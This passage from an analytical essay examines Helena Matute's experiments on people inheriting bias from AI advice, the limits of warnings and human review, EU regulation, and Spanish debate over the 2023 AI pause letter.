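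The third experiment was a preregistered repeat of the second. The warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI. Afterwards, the warned group's error rate was 15 per cent and the unwarned group's was 24, but this difference was not significant either. Vicente and Matute base their claim that the warning protects people on a comparison with participants who never had an AI. The unwarned group did significantly worse than these participants, and the warned group did not. This is indirect evidence that a warning works, and the direct comparison between the warned and unwarned groups did not confirm it.

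The results still favour warnings, because in all three experiments the warned volunteers made fewer errors once they were on their own. A short message probably helps a little, but it did not stop people from extending the AI's error to the evenly mixed pictures in either of the first two experiments. The third experiment also confirmed that people inherit the AI's bias, as unwarned volunteers made 24 per cent errors, compared with 6 per cent among those who had worked alone throughout.

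One reason for the modest benefit may be that people already know AI makes mistakes. The students who heard nothing about accuracy estimated afterwards that 22 per cent of the recommendations had been wrong. The true figure was 17 per cent, and both informed groups guessed less accurately. The uninformed students knew roughly how often the AI failed but still followed its wrong recommendations. They seem to have lacked a habit of checking each picture, and a general reminder does little to build one. A newspaper interview would presumably do even less, since these volunteers read their warning just before they started work.

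Warnings may also do harm that this task could not reveal. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. Volunteers in the tissue task could ignore the AI and still get nearly everything right, but a doctor with a difficult scan has more to lose by ignoring a system that is right five times out of six.

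## Concentrated power, regulation and the change after ChatGPT

If warning users about AI's errors helps only a little, more depends on the companies that build AI and the rules they must follow. Matute has said much less in public about companies and rules than about the human mind, and most of her recorded remarks on corporate power are complaints about secrecy.

### Who holds the data and the systems

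In their 2021 paper on voting and dating, Agudo Díaz and Matute complained that internet companies experiment on millions of people and keep the results to themselves. Matute's criticism later extended to secrecy about the systems themselves. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, an October 2023 article about the tissue experiments, she and Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, both argued that developers reveal too little about how they build and train their tools, which makes bias harder to remove.

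Matute made these remarks on separate occasions, but they are connected. A few companies hold both the records of people's behaviour and the systems trained on them. Outside researchers cannot inspect either, so they may miss a systematic error or an attempt to steer people. Meanwhile, users start making the same error, and their decisions become data for the next system. Matute told Scientific American she was very worried about the start of a loop that "will be very difficult to get out of".

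Outsiders can still investigate some AI systems. The same article cites two investigations from 2023. The technology publication Rest of World found ethnic and national stereotypes in popular image generators, and Bloomberg concluded that generative AI may show stronger racial and gender biases than people do. Anyone can ask an image generator for a thousand pictures and count what appears in them. A social media feed is harder to study, because each user sees a different selection and only the company sees them all. Matute's complaint therefore applies more strongly to feeds and rankings, the subject of her 2021 paper, than to generative systems.

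Secrecy also extends beyond the technology giants. Keith Dreyer, of the American College of Radiology, told the magazine that transparency is a problem even among approved medical AI tools. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates diagnostic software that learns from data, but no uniform federal rule requires developers to disclose that data. A disclosure requirement might fix this, but breaking up the largest companies would not.

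The Belgian philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh criticised concentrated power more directly than Matute. Interviewed for *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, a three-page report by Rodrigo Terrasa (2023) in the national daily El Mundo, he said it was undemocratic for a few large companies to control the development of AI. He thought this was the loss of control that people should fear, and he saw no sign that AI would become a superintelligence. Matute does not go this far in her recorded remarks. She objects to what the companies hide, and in 2021 she wanted a public discussion of who should own the data, but she has not said who should control the systems instead.

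### What she asks of regulators

Matute's clearest request for regulation is a single sentence in the October 2023 press release from the University of Deusto. The request is for evidence-based rules that cover the psychology of people working with AI as well as the technical features of the system. The press office did not present the sentence as a quotation from her, and the sentence mentions no law, agency or test.

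The tissue experiments suggest what such a rule could require. The imaginary AI made more errors than volunteers did on their own. An auditor who examined only the software would find its accuracy and perhaps its systematic error, but not that its advice made people worse at a task they could already do, or that some of the damage remained after the advice stopped. Finding this out requires comparing people who use the system with people who don't, and then testing the users again without it.

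Santa Cruz, in California, banned predictive policing software in 2020. Kidd suggested to Scientific American that officials who had used it for years might have internalised its likely bias. That is conjecture about Santa Cruz, but if people do inherit bias from AI systems, withdrawing a faulty system solves only part of the problem. Testing a system with its intended users before release would be safer than relying on a later ban.

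Two medical specialists doubted that regulators could learn much about medicine from the Deusto experiments. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard and editor of the journal npj Digital Medicine, considered the design "almost flawless" as psychology. But it involved no trained clinicians and no approved diagnostic software, so he thought it had very limited implications for doctors. Dreyer said the experiments' premise did not match medical imaging. Their objections are fair, because rules for hospitals need evidence from hospitals, and the demand for evidence-based regulation should apply to Matute's own evidence too. The press release partly acknowledges this by calling for more psychological and multidisciplinary research.

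Matute also told the magazine that everyone "needs to have a lot more knowledge of how these AI systems work". But her 2026 experiments give little reason to expect such knowledge to help much, since students who knew roughly how often the AI failed still followed its wrong advice.

### Whether a human reviewer is a safeguard

A common answer to AI errors is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the final decision or makes it with the system's advice. José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote *Ética para máquinas* ("Ethics for machines"), explained to Terrasa why this may fail. He considered the "delegation of decisions" the biggest ethical dilemma that AI poses, because having such powerful tools at hand influences people's choices and pushes them to systematically give up deciding for themselves.

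In two experiments for *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo Díaz, Matute and two colleagues asked volunteers to judge defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what the volunteers believed was an AI system. Some saw its assessment before giving their own judgement and others saw it afterwards. Wrong support made the volunteers less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. Agudo Díaz's publication list at Deusto University also includes a contribution on the order in which people receive wrong advice, for a Prague congress in July 2024.

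Reviewers should commit to a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, because someone who has already read it is no longer giving an independent opinion. This is only a partial remedy, since Glickman and Sharot's volunteers always answered first and their judgement still drifted towards the network's bias. Judging first seems to protect the current decision better than it protects the reviewer's judgement in later cases. It also takes time, and an office that bought the system to get through cases faster will be tempted to skip it.

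European law has moved somewhat closer to Matute's position. The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, it was still a proposal when El Mundo published its report two years later, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in courts, hiring and medicine. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Deusto press release called for psychological provisions of this kind, and this one was already in the 2021 draft.

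Yet Article 14 treats automation bias mainly as something reviewers should remain aware of, and in Matute's experiments awareness of the AI's errors gave weak protection. The article also does not specify whether reviewers should decide before or after they see the output, a difference that Agudo Díaz and her colleagues tested.

Other provisions of the Act address her complaints about manipulation and secrecy. It prohibits techniques that manipulate people without their awareness, but only where these distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would probably not cover a dating site that showed one face five times. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This helps with her 2023 complaint, though a summary is a poor way to find a particular error. A separate law, the Digital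 Services Act of 2022, comes closest to answering her 2021 complaint. It lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study the risks those platforms create.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

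The Spanish scientists who signed included Carles Sierra, director of the AI research institute at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), and the physicist Pablo Jarillo-Herrero of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023). Another signatory, Ulises Cortés of the national supercomputing centre in Barcelona, told Terrasa that what was happening on the internet was as if a Spanish Elon Musk had left a thousand cars in Madrid for anyone to use, including children, with no certification and no driving licence required.

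There is no good evidence that Matute signed the letter or asked for any other pause. Her dated statements contain no such request, though she was "very worried" about a loop of bias. Her experiments also give little support for a pause. The letter's proposal applied only to training models beyond GPT-4, and it would not have affected the "algorithms" that misled her volunteers, which were a false compatibility badge and a set of labels that the researchers had written themselves. The errors she studies can come from modest systems that hospitals or banks already use.

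The critics quoted in El Mundo had other reasons. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI at the University of Granada, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and suspected that some of the corporations behind the letter were losing the research race. Latorre shared the signatories' concern that society's laws were not ready, but wanted to speed up lawmaking instead of stopping the science. Coeckelbergh expected people to find ways around a moratorium. Cristina Urdiales, a robotics researcher at the University of Málaga, asked for transparency and at least a seal of certification, like the one on bananas from the Canary Islands. Her request was the closest to Matute's. Terrasa did not quote Matute or any other psychologist.

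Nuria Oliver (2023), a computer scientist who directs the research foundation ELLIS Alicante, made the fullest Spanish case against the letter in *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, published in El País on 3 May. She agreed that AI needs governance, but found the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" meaningless because OpenAI kept GPT-4's capabilities secret. She also thought six months was absurdly short, since Europe had already spent over two years on its AI Act. She blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future and, in her view, diverts attention from people alive today.

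Oliver's list of neglected risks is close to a summary of Matute's concerns. It includes algorithmic bias, the subliminal manipulation of behaviour, opaque systems and the concentration of power in an "oligopoly of companies". Oliver exaggerated when she wrote that the letter mentioned none of the risks on her list. The letter does not discuss bias or privacy, but it asks whether machines should flood people with propaganda, calls for more transparent systems, and objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Her point about the six months is also weaker than it looks, because the letter reserved that time for safety protocols and called for work on governance in parallel.

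Her stronger argument is that a public debate about extinction leaves less room for problems such as a biased hiring tool. Existential risk did get far more space than bias in Spanish newspapers that spring. Matute does not seem to have joined the exchange on either side. The two sets of worries have since moved closer together. The Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in September 2025, but in its declaration of March 2026 it also warned against "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

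### Before and after ChatGPT

Matute's Burgos lecture is undated, but one of her examples suggests that she gave it long before ChatGPT. According to the Universidad de Burgos, she said the EU had for years been funding Robot-Era, a project on robots for older people. The project ended in 2015, so the mid-2010s is a reasonable guess for the lecture's date.

Most of the examples Matute gave in Burgos were impressive. Companion robots could remind their owners to take their medicine, heat and serve food, and encourage them to go out for a walk. Other systems suggested reading to scientists, generated hypotheses and composed symphonies. She said diagnostic systems were proving very effective because they could draw on far more data than any human doctor. Her darkest remark was about work: "we still haven't decided what we are going to do with the humans". She called for a debate about what these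 machines should look like and what their arrival would mean psychologically. The university reported no remarks about concentrated power or regulation.

The CCCB conversation of 2 November 2022 took a similarly long view, although its title was already about bias. When announcing the event, the centre asked how artificial and natural intelligence differ and what relationship to expect between them in the coming decades.

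A year later, Matute had added the claim that people inherit AI's errors, and the Deusto press release now called for rules instead of debate. In Burgos she had presented diagnosis as a success for AI, but it had since become the setting for experiments on how AI misleads people. Her emphasis had changed more than her position, since a system can be very accurate on average and still make consistent errors. The notice for her 2024 talk in Madrid still described AI as potentially very beneficial. She no longer mentioned jobs or companion robots, but that may only reflect the occasion, since a lecture to doctoral students can cover more topics than an interview about a new paper.

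ChatGPT probably explains less of the change than the dates suggest. Matute had published on algorithmic persuasion in 2021 and on human biases in AI in 2022, before the public excitement. She then had more alarming results of her own to report. ChatGPT clearly changed how others introduced her work. The University of Deusto pointed in its press release to systems that can converse like a human, and argued that such feats had given AI an image of high reliability. Scientific American mentioned ChatGPT in the second sentence of its article. The experiments both were describing used two-coloured pictures with labels, not a chatbot.

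Her tone is harder to trace because her most worried recorded statements appeared in an American magazine, and few dated interviews with the Spanish press are available to show whether she spoke as strongly in Spain.
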